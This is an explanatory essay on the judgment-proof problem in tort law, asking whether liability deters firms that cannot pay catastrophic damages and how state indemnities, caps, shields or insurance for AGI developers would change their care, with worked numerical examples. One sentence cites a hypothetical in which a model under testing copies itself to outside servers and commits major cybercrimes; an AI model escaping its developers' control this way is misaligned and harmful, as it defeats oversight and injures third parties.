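# Judgment-proof operators: does liability for catastrophes deter firms that cannot pay, and what would indemnifying AGI operators change?

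## How liability is meant to deter, and why some operators cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot fully pay the damages a court could hold it liable for. Some lawyers use the term only for people who own nothing. The economist Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, uses it for anyone who would fall short by any amount, so even a large company is judgment-proof if the accident is large enough. Suppose a firm with $5 billion in assets does work that could cause $100 billion of harm, and the state, wanting the work to continue, offers to pay any damages the firm comes to owe. Victims would then collect far more than the firm could pay them. Whether the public would also be less safe depends on how careful the threat of damages had made the firm before the offer, when it could lose at most $5 billion.

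Disasters have caused harm on this scale before. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Legislators first faced the question of who should pay for accidents this large in the 1950s, with nuclear power. The same question now arises for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do, because a firm that built it might cause far more harm than it could pay for.

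### Damages as a price on risk

Tort law decides when someone who causes harm must pay the victim. The payment compensates the victim, and the prospect of having to pay is supposed to change behavior beforehand. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) sets out the standard reasoning. Suppose a firm spends x on care to make an accident less likely or less severe, p(x) is the probability of an accident, and h is the harm it causes. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h. If the firm must pay h after every accident, that sum is also its own expected cost, so the level of care that is cheapest for the firm is also best for society.

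Suppose the firm's activity carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of the $100 billion accident, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. A containment system costing $20 million a year would halve that chance. The system and the remaining expected harm would total $70 million a year, compared with $100 million without the system. A firm that expects to pay for every accident in full will therefore buy the system without being ordered to.

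That is how strict liability works. The operator (the firm that runs the hazardous activity) pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If courts require the containment system, a firm that installs it owes nothing after an accident, while a firm that skips it saves $20 million but takes on $100 million in expected damages. So the firm installs the system under this rule too.

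The two rules differ in their effect on the activity level, meaning whether and how much a firm engages in the risky activity. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) treats this separately from how carefully the firm acts. Even with the system running, $50 million of expected harm a year remains. Suppose the activity earns $40 million a year before the cost of care. Under strict liability, the firm counts $70 million in costs and shuts the activity down, which is the right result because the activity costs more than it brings in. Under negligence, the firm counts only the $20 million for the system and carries on, leaving people nearby to bear the remaining risk.

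Negligence is also harder for courts to apply. They have to decide how much care a firm should have taken and how much it took, and they cannot hold it to a precaution they cannot observe. This could be a serious problem for AI. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that judges and juries may lack the technical expertise to assess a developer's care, and that negligence is the default rule in the United States for companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Strict liability could apply to these companies if a court classed their work as abnormally dangerous, like storing explosives in a populated area, or treated their models as products. But courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and in 2024 there was little or no case law on general-purpose models.

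Liability matters most when the victims have no dealings with the firm. Customers who can see that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, which gives the maker a reason to improve safety even without a lawsuit. But someone whose bank fails because an AI model escaped from a test never bought anything from the laboratory. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, finds that market pressure does too little to make firms guard against such catastrophes.

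### Where the ability to pay runs out

All of this reasoning assumes that the firm pays h, but under limited liability it may not. Shareholders can generally lose only what they invested, however much the corporation owes. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, argue that this rule has no good justification as applied to tort victims, though it has prevailed for more than a century.

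When damages exceed what a corporation owns, it goes bankrupt and its creditors divide what is left. Secured lenders, who hold a claim on particular assets, are paid first. Tort victims share the remainder with the ordinary creditors in proportion to what each is owed. So if the $5 billion firm had borrowed $3 billion against its buildings and equipment, the victims of the $100 billion accident would recover at most $2 billion. The owners would have had only $2 billion of their own at stake. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that the ranking of creditors gives a hazardous firm a reason to finance itself with debt.

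Firms have other ways to limit how much they can be made to pay. Hansmann and Kraakman describe tobacco and hazardous-waste companies that put their dangerous operations into separate subsidiaries, and an oil company that, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, planned to hire independent contractors to carry its crude. Owners can also dissolve a firm before the claims arrive. State law commonly keeps shareholders liable for three to five years after a dissolution, but some hazards stay hidden longer. Abolishing limited liability would raise the limit on what victims can recover but not remove it, because shareholders can go bankrupt too.

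In the running example, even a debt-free firm can pay only a twentieth of the harm, so its expected liability drops from $100 million a year to $5 million. Shavell's 1986 model describes how such a drop affects the care a firm takes. The legal claim may also be smaller than the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that judges sometimes find ways to limit liability that they regard as "enormous" or "indeterminate." In the extreme case of human extinction, Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* notes, there would be no one to bring a lawsuit.

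An operator's residual exposure is what it still stands to lose through liability when it cannot pay in full. A firm with $5 billion that faces $100 billion in liability can pay only a small part of it, but would lose everything it has. The loss may even exceed $5 billion. Investors who expect large future profits may value a firm with $5 billion in cash and equipment at several times that amount, and this extra value as a continuing business, called going-concern value, is also at risk if the firm fails.

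Friedman separates two consequences of a firm's inability to pay damages. The firm has too little reason to avoid the harm, and its victims are not fully compensated. A state promise to pay the damages helps the victims, but its effect on the firm's incentive to avoid the harm is disputed.

### Indemnity, cap, shield and insurance

"Protecting" an operator from liability can mean any of four arrangements, which leave victims and operators in very different positions. The table applies each to the firm with $5 billion in assets, no debts and a $100 billion accident.

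| Arrangement | Who pays the victims | What the operator still loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | The firm pays up to $5 billion; victims bear the other $95 billion | All its assets |
| Full state indemnity | The state pays $100 billion | No damages; perhaps business, reputation and fines |
| Liability cap of $2 billion | The firm pays $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Liability cap of $20 billion | The firm pays up to $5 billion | All its assets, as with no cap |
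| Complete liability shield | Nobody, unless a separate fund exists | No damages; perhaps business and reputation |
| Insurance up to $1 billion | The insurer pays $1 billion and the firm up to $5 billion | Premiums beforehand, then all its assets |

An indemnity is a promise, here by the state, to pay the damages that an operator owes. Victims keep their legal claim, and how much the operator could still lose depends on how the indemnity is drafted. The standard US clause for government contractors, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), covers claims by outsiders for death, injury and property damage, along with reasonable litigation costs, where these arise from a risk that the contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear. The contractor still bears its insurance deductible and any lost profit. If its directors or senior managers cause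 the damage through willful misconduct or bad faith, it also loses cover for its own property and for the government's claims against it, but the indemnity still covers outsiders' claims.

The US Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) explains that every department contract involving the risk of a nuclear incident must include an indemnity. In 2005 Congress set the amount at $10 billion, adjusted for inflation every five years. Contractors pay no fee for the indemnity, but they face civil penalties for breaking nuclear safety rules. Congress introduced these penalties in 1988, in the same amendments that made the indemnity mandatory. A government can therefore indemnify an operator against damages and threaten it with civil penalties instead.

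The state could also promise to pay only after the operator had used up its own money. The firm in the example would then lose its $5 billion, as it would have without the promise, and the state would cover the other $95 billion. Friedman considers the same arrangement for a scheme in which AI companies would cover one another's excess damages, with a firm's solvency serving as a kind of deductible. Much of the disagreement about indemnities concerns those that pay from the first dollar or close to it.

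A liability cap is a legal maximum on what an operator owes for one accident. Victims bear any harm above the cap unless another law compensates them. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for US nuclear power accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry. A cap changes what the operator pays only if it is below what the operator could have paid anyway. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) relies on this in proposing compulsory insurance for AI developers and a cap well above what they are expected to be able to pay. Caps and indemnities are often combined. For the Department of Energy's contractors, the limit on liability equals the amount of the indemnity.

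A liability shield bars or narrows victims' claims, so that neither the operator nor the state need pay. The PREP Act, a US law for public health emergencies, gives the makers and distributors of vaccines and other countermeasures immunity from suit except for willful misconduct. A Treasury fund compensates eligible people for serious injuries or deaths directly caused by a countermeasure, according to *PREP Act Questions and Answers* from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. Without such a fund, a shield leaves victims worse off than an indemnity would, though the operator escapes damages either way. Legislators can also make a shield conditional. Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss shields that protect an AI company only while it follows set safety standards, and worry that companies would then have less reason to exceed those standards.

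Insurance and an indemnity both compensate the victim, but an insured operator pays a premium every year whether or not anything goes wrong. Both create moral hazard, the weakening of care when someone else will bear the loss. Insurers counter it with deductibles, inspections, refusals of cover and premiums that rise with the risk, and Trout argues that these tools sometimes leave a firm more careful than liability alone would. They work only to the extent that the insurer can see what the firm is doing. A more basic obstacle is that a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance. If the firm in the example insured itself for the full $100 billion, 95 percent of its premium would cover losses it would never otherwise have borne.

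### The two positions and the possible operators

Some law-and-economics scholars argue that a firm facing a catastrophe far beyond its means has too little at stake for liability to affect its care much. If so, a state promise to pay the firm's damages would reduce safety only a little. Others argue that such a firm still has reason to be careful, because it wants to survive, protect its remaining assets and reputation, and avoid legal costs. If they are right, an indemnity can weaken these incentives and make the public less safe.

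An AGI operator might be a private developer working on its own account, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, or it might be a contractor on a government project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). Forecasters in *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* gave a 14 percent chance that a consortium of laboratories under US government leadership would be the first to build a specified kind of highly advanced AI, and a 9 percent chance that a single private contractor would do so for the government. If a US-led project built it first, they gave a 46 percent chance that the project would be under military or intelligence control.

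How an AGI developer might be indemnified depends on whether it has a government contract. The contractors' indemnity clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation covers any risk that a contract defines as unusually hazardous, not just nuclear risk, so an agency could in principle use it for AGI development. A private developer without a government contract would probably need a new statute. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare something similar, a federal backstop modeled on Price-Anderson for catastrophic AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb.

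## The case that liability barely deters a firm that cannot pay

The $20 million containment system is worth buying for a firm that could pay for a $100 billion accident in full. It is not worth buying for a firm with $5 billion in assets, because halving the risk saves that firm only $2.5 million a year in expected damages. If the smaller firm considers only its own costs, it won't buy the system without some incentive other than liability.

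Summers analyzed this effect in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), for injurers who are indifferent to risk and have no insurance. In 1986 Shavell published a more general model that also covers injurers who dislike risk and injurers who can insure. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, observe that almost all the later literature rests on the same basic set-up. In both Summers's and Shavell's models, the firm takes too little care even though it knows the risk exactly and calculates correctly.

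### Shavell's model

A firm takes care x, which leaves a chance p(x) of an accident that causes harm L. Efficient care is the level that minimizes x + p(x)L, and under strict liability a firm that can pay in full will choose it. A firm that cannot pay in full loses only its assets, y. If it is indifferent to risk, it minimizes x + p(x)·min(y, L), where min(y, L) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. Miceli and Segerson (2002) write the model this way in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*.

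For society, the firm should spend on care until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, but the firm stops when the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of its own expected losses. Society's rule is 1 + p′(x)L = 0 and the firm's is 1 + p′(x)y = 0, where p′(x) is the change in the chance of an accident from one more dollar of care. Because each additional dollar reduces that chance by less than the one before, and y is smaller than L, the firm stops too early.

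According to Shavell's Proposition 1, a firm under strict liability takes no care if it has very few assets. Above some level of assets it starts to take care, and it takes more the more it owns. If it is indifferent to risk, it reaches the efficient level of care only when its assets match the harm. A firm with little to lose skips even the first precautions, which are usually cheap and effective, because the first dollar it spends on them would save it less than a dollar.

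Shavell treats care as effort rather than money, so taking care does not reduce the assets that victims could claim. Beard later objected that when a firm spends money on care, part of that money would otherwise have gone to victims, which makes care cheaper for the firm. Trout and Shavell both note that this matters little when accidents are unlikely.

### What the firm spends: an illustration

Suppose an accident at a hypothetical firm would cause $100 billion of harm and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year if the firm spends nothing on care. Spending x a year on care lowers that chance to p(x) = 1% × e^(−x/$10m), so every $23 million of yearly spending cuts it tenfold.

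Efficient care then costs about $46 million a year. It lowers the chance of an accident to 0.01 percent and leaves $10 million a year in expected harm, so the total cost to society is about $56 million a year.

A firm with $5 billion in assets spends about $16 million on care. The chance of an accident is then 0.2 percent a year, twenty times the efficient level, and the expected harm is $200 million a year. Spending another $30 million on care would prevent $190 million of that harm, but the firm won't do so because its own expected losses would fall by only $9.5 million.

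A firm with $1 billion spends nothing on care. Spending its first million dollars would lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to about 0.9 percent, which would spare the public about $95 million in expected harm. But the firm itself would save only about $950,000, slightly less than it spent.

| Firm's assets | Yearly care under strict liability | Yearly chance of accident | Expected harm a year | Yearly care under negligence |
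|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0 | 1% | $1 billion | $0 |
| $5 billion | $16 million | 0.2% | $200 million | $16 million |
| $20 billion | $30 million | 0.05% | $50 million | $30 million |
| $40 billion | $37 million | 0.025% | $25 million | $46 million |
| $100 billion | $46 million | 0.01% | $10 million | $46 million |

(The chance of an accident and the expected harm are those under strict liability.)

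Once the possible harm exceeds everything a firm owns, a larger harm gives it no more reason to take care, because it can't lose more than it has. If the accident could cost $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, efficient care would rise from $46 million to $69 million a year, but the firm with $5 billion would still spend $16 million. The gap between the care a firm takes and the care it should take therefore widens as the possible accident gets worse, which is probably the best reason to think that liability is a poor tool against catastrophes in particular.

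Liability gives a firm that cannot pay even less reason to take precautions that make an accident smaller. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate care that makes accidents rarer from care that makes them less severe, and they treat insolvency as a cap on the damages a firm pays. Suppose an emergency plan would reduce the harm from an accident from $100 billion to $50 billion. The firm with $5 billion goes bankrupt either way, so it gains nothing from the plan, however little the plan costs. It has a reason to limit the damage only if it can bring the total below what it owns.

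### Why negligence does somewhat better

Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes the required care owes nothing after an accident. That makes the last few million dollars of care far more valuable to the firm, because they remove its liability instead of making it slightly less likely. This leads to the second half of Shavell's Proposition 1, which is that a firm with few assets ignores the legal standard and takes the same care as under strict liability, but switches to efficient care once its assets exceed a certain level, which is lower than the harm.

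In the illustration, meeting the standard costs $46 million a year. The firm with $5 billion does not meet it, because its cheapest negligent option costs only $26 million, made up of $16 million spent on care and $10 million in expected damages. Negligence costs a richer firm more because it has more to lose. The two options cost the same when assets reach about $37 billion, and at that point the firm's spending on care jumps from $36 million to $46 million. Under strict liability, it would need the full $100 billion in assets before it spent that much.

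This advantage may not be real, though it would be welcome because courts already apply negligence by default to American companies building frontier AI. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that the standard model leaves out the causation rule that lets a negligent firm escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even with proper care.

In Shavell's version, a firm with $50 billion meets the standard. With the causation rule, it can spend $39 million a year on care and accept a 0.02 percent annual chance of an accident. Half of those accidents would have happened anyway, so it expects to pay $5 million a year in damages. Its total of $44 million is less than the $46 million that full compliance costs, so it deliberately falls short of the standard. In this illustration, the same is true of every firm with less than $100 billion, and negligence is no better than strict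 liability. This depends on whether a court could work out, after a disaster, if better care would have prevented it. If it couldn't, Shavell's result might still hold.

None of this helps with the firm that has $5 billion. It spends $16 million under either rule.

### Too much activity and too little insurance

A firm that pays for less than the full harm its accidents cause will also take on activities that nobody should undertake. One of Shavell's examples is an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because the utility can never be made to pay more than its $100 million in assets.

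In his notation, the firm goes ahead whenever its benefit b exceeds x + p(x)y, when it should go ahead only if b exceeds x + p(x)L. The firm with $5 billion counts $26 million a year in costs, so it goes ahead if the activity earns more than that. But the activity would cost society $56 million a year even with efficient care, and it costs $216 million with the care this firm actually takes. A project earning $100 million a year would be worth having if the firm took efficient care. Because the firm takes less, the project does more harm than good, even though the firm makes a healthy profit from it.

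Insurance could restore deterrence if the firm bought it, because an insurer that watched the firm closely would charge it for the whole risk. But a judgment-proof firm has less reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. In Shavell's model, an injurer who cannot pay in full therefore never insures if it is indifferent to risk, and insures only above a certain level of wealth if it dislikes risk.

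Buying insurance would raise the costs of the firm with $5 billion from $26 million to $56 million, of which $46 million is for the care that the insurer would demand and $10 million is for the premium. Shavell finds even less demand for insurance under a negligence rule, since a firm can avoid liability by meeting the legal standard, though he allows that firms might insure if they were unsure how a court would judge them. Trout concludes that firms will insure against liabilities "they are essentially immune to" only if the law compels them. Compulsory insurance is one of several remedies that economists have proposed for insolvency.

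### Shedding assets before the accident

Owners can reduce the firm's assets, which we have so far taken as fixed, and the prospect of liability gives them a reason to do so.

In the 1990s, accidents involving taxis and hired cars in New York City rose by 41 percent, and many victims could not collect the damages that courts had awarded them. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier 2008) explains how cab owners avoided paying. A cab's most valuable asset was its medallion, the license to operate, then worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed so heavily against their medallions that little remained for victims to seize. Those with large fleets split them into many small companies, each with two or three medallions. Most cabs carried only minimal insurance. In a 2005 draft of the paper, Che and Spier mention a man left permanently disabled who settled for $132,000 after a jury had awarded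 him $3.2 million.

In one model, a cab owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion, and the cab earns $200. An accident would do $1,000 of harm. Operating the cab carefully takes $18 worth of effort and lowers the chance of an accident from 20 to 10 percent, which prevents $100 of expected harm. If the lender has first claim on the medallion, an accident costs the owner only the $200 in earnings. Care then saves the owner an expected $20, slightly more than the $18 of effort. But the owner could instead borrow $500 against the medallion and the earnings together and spend the extra $200 immediately. The owner would then have nothing left to lose in an accident, and so no financial reason to take care.

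Che and Spier prove a general version of this. A firm that can borrow freely will borrow against everything it will earn and then take no precautions, even if it could have paid for every accident in full before it took on the debt. In their model, care falls because of how much the firm borrows. For a given loan, repaying the lender before victims improves care, because the lender takes less risk and charges less interest, which leaves the owner with more to lose. If victims came ahead of the lender on the $300 loan, higher interest would cut the owner's stake from $200 to $167, and spending $18 on care would no longer be worthwhile for the owner.

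LoPucki's *Death of Liability* (1996) argued that American firms were putting their wealth out of victims' reach. LoPucki compares the liability system to a poker game in which players choose how many chips to risk, and those who hold chips back can win almost as much as everyone else. The legal scholar Schwarcz objected that borrowing protects the owners only if the borrowed money leaves the firm. A firm that sells its future income for cash has swapped one asset for another, and victims can seize the cash. Che and Spier answer that the firm can pay the money out as dividends, buy back its own shares or raise its managers' salaries. It can also sell a factory to a separate company and lease it back.

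The firm with $5 billion could do the same. Suppose it borrows $4 billion against its assets and hands the money to its shareholders. It now has $1 billion to lose, so it stops spending on care. Its expected costs from care and damages fall from $26 million to $10 million a year, while the expected harm to the public rises from $200 million to $1 billion.

A real firm can borrow only what lenders expect to get back, and a company whose value lies mostly in profits it hopes to make someday has less to pledge as collateral than the owner of a taxi medallion. Still, a firm's balance sheet before an accident may overstate what victims could collect afterward.

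### From weak deterrence to a cheap indemnity

Several writers have applied this reasoning to AI. Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, argues that a frontier AI firm's liability is limited in practice to what it can pay, so the firm has no financial reason to keep adding precautions. This is close to Shavell's model, in which the firm takes some care and then stops. Friedman adds that these firms are racing one another, and any firm that diverts computing power or money to safety may fall behind. If so, each precaution puts the firm at a competitive disadvantage on top of its price, and a firm that cannot pay full damages will stop adding precautions even sooner.

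Even Weil (2024), who wants liability to be the centerpiece of AI governance, concedes in *The limits of liability* that some harms would be too large for any court to enforce an award, and that developers would have too little reason to prevent them. He proposes heavy damages for smaller accidents that point to the larger danger, but admits that this fails if the catastrophe comes without warning.

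The case for thinking that an indemnity would cost little in safety goes one step further than any of this. Set out in full, it runs:

1. The harm that the operator might cause is far greater than its assets.
2. In deciding how much care to take, the operator counts only what it could lose, which is its assets.
3. The threat of liability is therefore small compared with the harm, and the operator takes much less care than it should.
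4. An indemnity removes only this small threat, so it removes little care.

Whether the first premise holds depends on the facts about the operator and the accident. The second is an assumption of Shavell's model. It seems reasonable for damages, since no court can collect more than the firm has, and firms that move their assets out of reach reduce the threat further. But it leaves out any other harm an accident might do to the operator. In the model, the third premise follows from the first two, and the illustration gives a rough idea of the size of the shortfall.

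The fourth step is the disputed one, but it is exactly right for some firms. The firm with $1 billion already spends nothing on care when it is fully exposed to liability, so a promise to pay its damages cannot make it spend less. If Che and Spier are right that owners will strip a firm of its assets, many more firms could end up in the same position.

A political argument also supports the fourth step. Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments cannot credibly refuse to help the victims of a major disaster or to rescue a critical industry. A firm that already expects a rescue has even less to fear from liability, and a written promise would change its behavior less. But a government could pay every victim and still let the operator go bankrupt.

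The fourth step needs a further argument for a firm that does take some care because of liability. In the third premise, the threat is "small" only relative to the harm. A $5 billion loss may not be small to the people who own the $5 billion, even if the harm is $100 billion. The firm takes much less care than it should, but we cannot infer from this how much of its remaining care it would give up if the threat disappeared.

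This is easy to miss because a very similar argument holds for the high liability cap that Trout proposes for AI developers. A cap above what developers could pay leaves them with just as much to lose, so it need not make them careless. An indemnity that pays from the first dollar, however, removes their liability losses entirely. Under Trout's proposal for a government indemnity, developers would have to join the scheme and pay a fee that rises with the risk they create, because he thinks the fee would make them careful. He criticizes the old indemnity fees for commercial nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output, and so gave operators no reason to reduce risk in any other way.

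Shavell does not take the fourth step either. He concludes that liability gives a judgment-proof firm inadequate incentives, which is a weaker claim than that it gives almost none. In a note on compulsory insurance, he imagines a utility with $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot see how well the utility trains its workers or how often it inspects the plant, the utility might skimp on both. Without the policy, its own $200 million would be at risk, and Shavell thinks it might then pay for the training and inspections.

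## The case that the remaining exposure still disciplines

In the illustration, the firm with $5 billion in assets can lose only a twentieth of the $100 billion that its accident would cost. That exposure still leads it to spend $16 million a year on care, which cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. Full liability would cut the chance to 0.01 percent, so the limited exposure achieves about four-fifths of the reduction that full liability would.

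This is consistent with Shavell. The firm still takes much less care than it should, but the care it takes prevents $800 million of expected harm a year, and an indemnity could end that care.

### The cheapest precautions come first

Suppose the state promises to pay all of the firm's damages, without charging the firm or monitoring it. If liability was the firm's only reason to take care, it now spends nothing on care, and the chance of an accident rises from 0.2 percent back to 1 percent. The firm saves the $26 million a year that care and expected damages used to cost it, while the expected harm rises from $200 million a year to $1 billion.

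The same promise has very different effects on poorer and richer firms.

| Firm's assets and liability rule | Yearly chance of accident, no indemnity | Yearly chance with full indemnity | Increase | Added expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, strict liability | 1% | 1% | None | $0 |
| $5 billion, strict liability | 0.2% | 1% | 5 times | $800 million |
| $40 billion, strict liability | 0.025% | 1% | 40 times | $975 million |
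| $40 billion, negligence | 0.01% | 1% | 100 times | $990 million |

Indemnifying the firm with $40 billion does only slightly more harm than indemnifying the firm with $5 billion, because the first few million dollars of care prevent most of the harm. The hundredfold increase is also the least certain figure here, because it assumes that the richer firm fully meets the negligence standard. If courts apply the causation rule, that firm takes the same care as under strict liability, and the increase is fortyfold. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence when care costs money, which reverses Shavell's ranking of the two rules.

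A small stake produces this much safety only if the first precautions are cheap compared with the stake. In the illustration, the first dollar of care saves a firm more than a dollar only if the firm has over $1 billion to lose. If every precaution cost ten times as much, that threshold would rise to $10 billion, and the firm with $5 billion would take no care, with or without an indemnity. The same would be true if the chance of an accident without care were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. Similarly, the firm refuses to buy the $20 million containment system even when fully exposed, so an indemnity cannot make that decision worse.

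This objection is serious because catastrophes are rare. But the relevant probability is that of an accident at a firm that takes no care, which could be far higher than the accident rate in an industry where firms do take care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, assumes that the first bit of care is so effective that anyone with any assets will take some. On that assumption, a full indemnity always reduces care. In the 1986 model, by contrast, the poorest firms take none. Which model fits a hazard depends on how much the first precautions cost and how well they work.

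The fivefold increase also depends on the firm having no other reason to be careful. If a regulator already required the firm to spend $10 million a year on care and could enforce the rule, an indemnity would raise the chance of an accident from 0.2 percent to only 0.37 percent. The indemnity would change nothing if the regulator required $16 million, or if the owners had already borrowed against the firm until only $1 billion was at stake.

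The illustration may understate how strongly the threat of ruin affects a firm, because it treats a 1 percent chance of losing $5 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $50 million. Shavell notes that injurers who dislike risk would presumably take more than the efficient level of care if their assets matched the harm. It is unclear how much this matters for companies. Trout treats firms as typically indifferent to risk, but a founder whose whole fortune is in one company might not be indifferent.

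### Accidents the firm could pay for

The examples so far have assumed that every accident costs $100 billion. Most accidents are much smaller, and a firm that could not pay for a catastrophe may still be able to pay for these. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) models a firm whose accidents vary in size. Its owners pay for the small ones and let the firm go bankrupt after one that costs more than the firm is worth. In *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003), the firm likewise pays for the whole harm when it can and hands over everything it owns when it cannot.

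The firm bears the full cost of any accident it can afford to pay for, just as a solvent firm would. An indemnity that pays from the first dollar removes this exposure, while one that pays only after the firm has used up its own money preserves it. The table compares the two indemnities for the firm with $5 billion, using invented but plausible accident rates.

| Harm from one accident | Yearly chance | Expected harm a year | Firm expects to pay, no indemnity | Firm expects to pay, first-dollar cover | Firm expects to pay, excess-only cover |
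|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | $10 million | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| $1 billion | 1% | $10 million | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | $100 million | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
| All accidents | | $120 million | $25 million | $0 | $25 million |

The two smaller kinds of accident cause only a sixth of the expected harm, but they make up four-fifths of what the firm expects to pay. A safeguard that halved the likelihood of the catastrophe would be worth $2.5 million a year to the firm, or $12.5 million if it also halved the likelihood of the smaller accidents. A firm exposed to liability would therefore buy the broader safeguard for $10 million, mostly to avoid the smaller accidents, and would prevent $50 million a year of expected catastrophic harm as a side effect, whereas a firm with first-dollar cover would not buy it at any price.

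This argument depends on small and large accidents having the same causes. Better training and more careful testing might prevent both. But if a catastrophe would have different causes, the firm could become very good at avoiding $100 million accidents without making a $100 billion accident any less likely.

Exposure can also lead a firm to limit the damage from an accident. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that when care can reduce only the size of the harm, a firm takes either the efficient amount or none. It takes the efficient amount if the care costs no more than the chance of an accident times the amount by which the firm's assets exceed the reduced harm. Suppose an emergency plan would shrink the $100 billion accident to $1 billion, and the accident has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year. The plan would save the firm $4 million a year in expected damages and society $99 million,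 but the firm will adopt it only if it costs less than $4 million a year. The firm would therefore turn down many worthwhile plans, but with first-dollar cover it would turn down all of them.

Shavell's 2005 paper helps to show which part of an indemnity weakens a firm's reason to take care. A firm with assets y and free cover c against a harm h stands to lose the smaller of y and h − c. For the $100 billion accident, the first $95 billion of cover makes no difference to the firm, because it would go bankrupt anyway. Only the last $5 billion reduces its incentive. Shavell gives the example of a person with $200,000 who faces a $1 million claim and would lose everything with or without a $500,000 policy. Paying a $30,000 premium for the policy would reduce care slightly, because the person would have only $170,000 left to lose, but a free indemnity does not have this effect.

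An indemnity covering only the damages beyond what the firm can pay would therefore ensure that victims are paid in full without reducing the firm's care. Extending it to the $5 billion the firm could pay itself would protect only the firm's owners and lenders, because the victims would receive nothing more.

Those who expect an indemnity to reduce safety only slightly can accept all of this and still defend one that excludes ordinary accidents. The US contractors' clause comes close, since it has a deductible and covers only unusually hazardous or nuclear risks. An indemnity could also apply only to accidents above a certain size. But if it then paid the whole bill, the firm would owe $1 billion after a $1 billion accident and nothing after a $100 billion one, so it would have no financial reason to stop the first from turning into the second.

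### What the owners lose if the firm fails

Bankruptcy can also cost the owners the firm's going-concern value. In the model that van 't Veld and colleagues use, owners can lose up to the market value of the whole firm, and they will even put in new money to pay for an accident if the damages are less than that.

Suppose investors value the firm with $5 billion in assets at $20 billion because they expect large profits. If an accident could cost its owners the whole $20 billion, the firm spends $30 million a year on care instead of $16 million, and the chance of an accident falls from 0.2 percent to 0.05 percent. The firm also faces the full cost of any accident up to $20 billion. An indemnity that let it carry on as if nothing had happened would raise the chance of a catastrophe twentyfold.

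Shavell considers a similar case in a note to the 2005 paper, where the money an injurer earns from the activity would also go to victims. The injurer then acts as if it had y + g to lose, where y is its assets and g is the gain, and generally takes more care. He says his main conclusions still hold as long as y + g is less than the harm. A firm worth $20 billion still takes too little care when it could cause $100 billion of harm.

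Whether an indemnity removes this incentive depends on what would destroy the business. If damages alone would ruin it, an indemnity saves it. But a catastrophe might drive away customers or lead the government to shut the firm down, even if the state paid every claim. The owners would then lose $15 billion of expected profits with or without an indemnity, which would protect only the $5 billion in assets. In the illustration, the firm's spending on care would fall from $30 million to $27 million, and the chance of an accident would rise by a third, to 0.067 percent. When a firm's going-concern value is large, an indemnity therefore greatly weakens its incentive to take care if it also protects future profits, but does fairly little harm if the accident would wipe them out anyway.

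Some firms have little going-concern value to lose. In the model of van 't Veld and colleagues, a firm that charges just enough to attract investors is worth no more than its capital cost. Market power makes a firm more valuable and therefore more careful, but any firm with enough at stake to take efficient care charges more than the socially best price.

A firm's wish to survive can also make it less careful. Trout draws on a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric, in which a firm can fail either because it owes damages or because it makes too little profit. If damages are the greater threat, the firm may take even more care than a fully solvent one. If low profits are the greater threat, spending on safety brings failure closer, and the firm takes less care than Shavell's model predicts. Trout describes frontier AI developers as in an "existential race" for market share, which suggests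 some may worry more about falling behind than about being sued.

The incentive is also weakest when a firm is close to failing, because its owners have little left to protect. This would fit the finding in *Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge 2023) that US firms' releases of water pollutants above their permitted limits rose by 50 percent as they approached bankruptcy.

### When insolvent firms take more care than expected

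Beard's *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) showed that when care costs money rather than effort, a firm that might go bankrupt can take too much care as well as too little.

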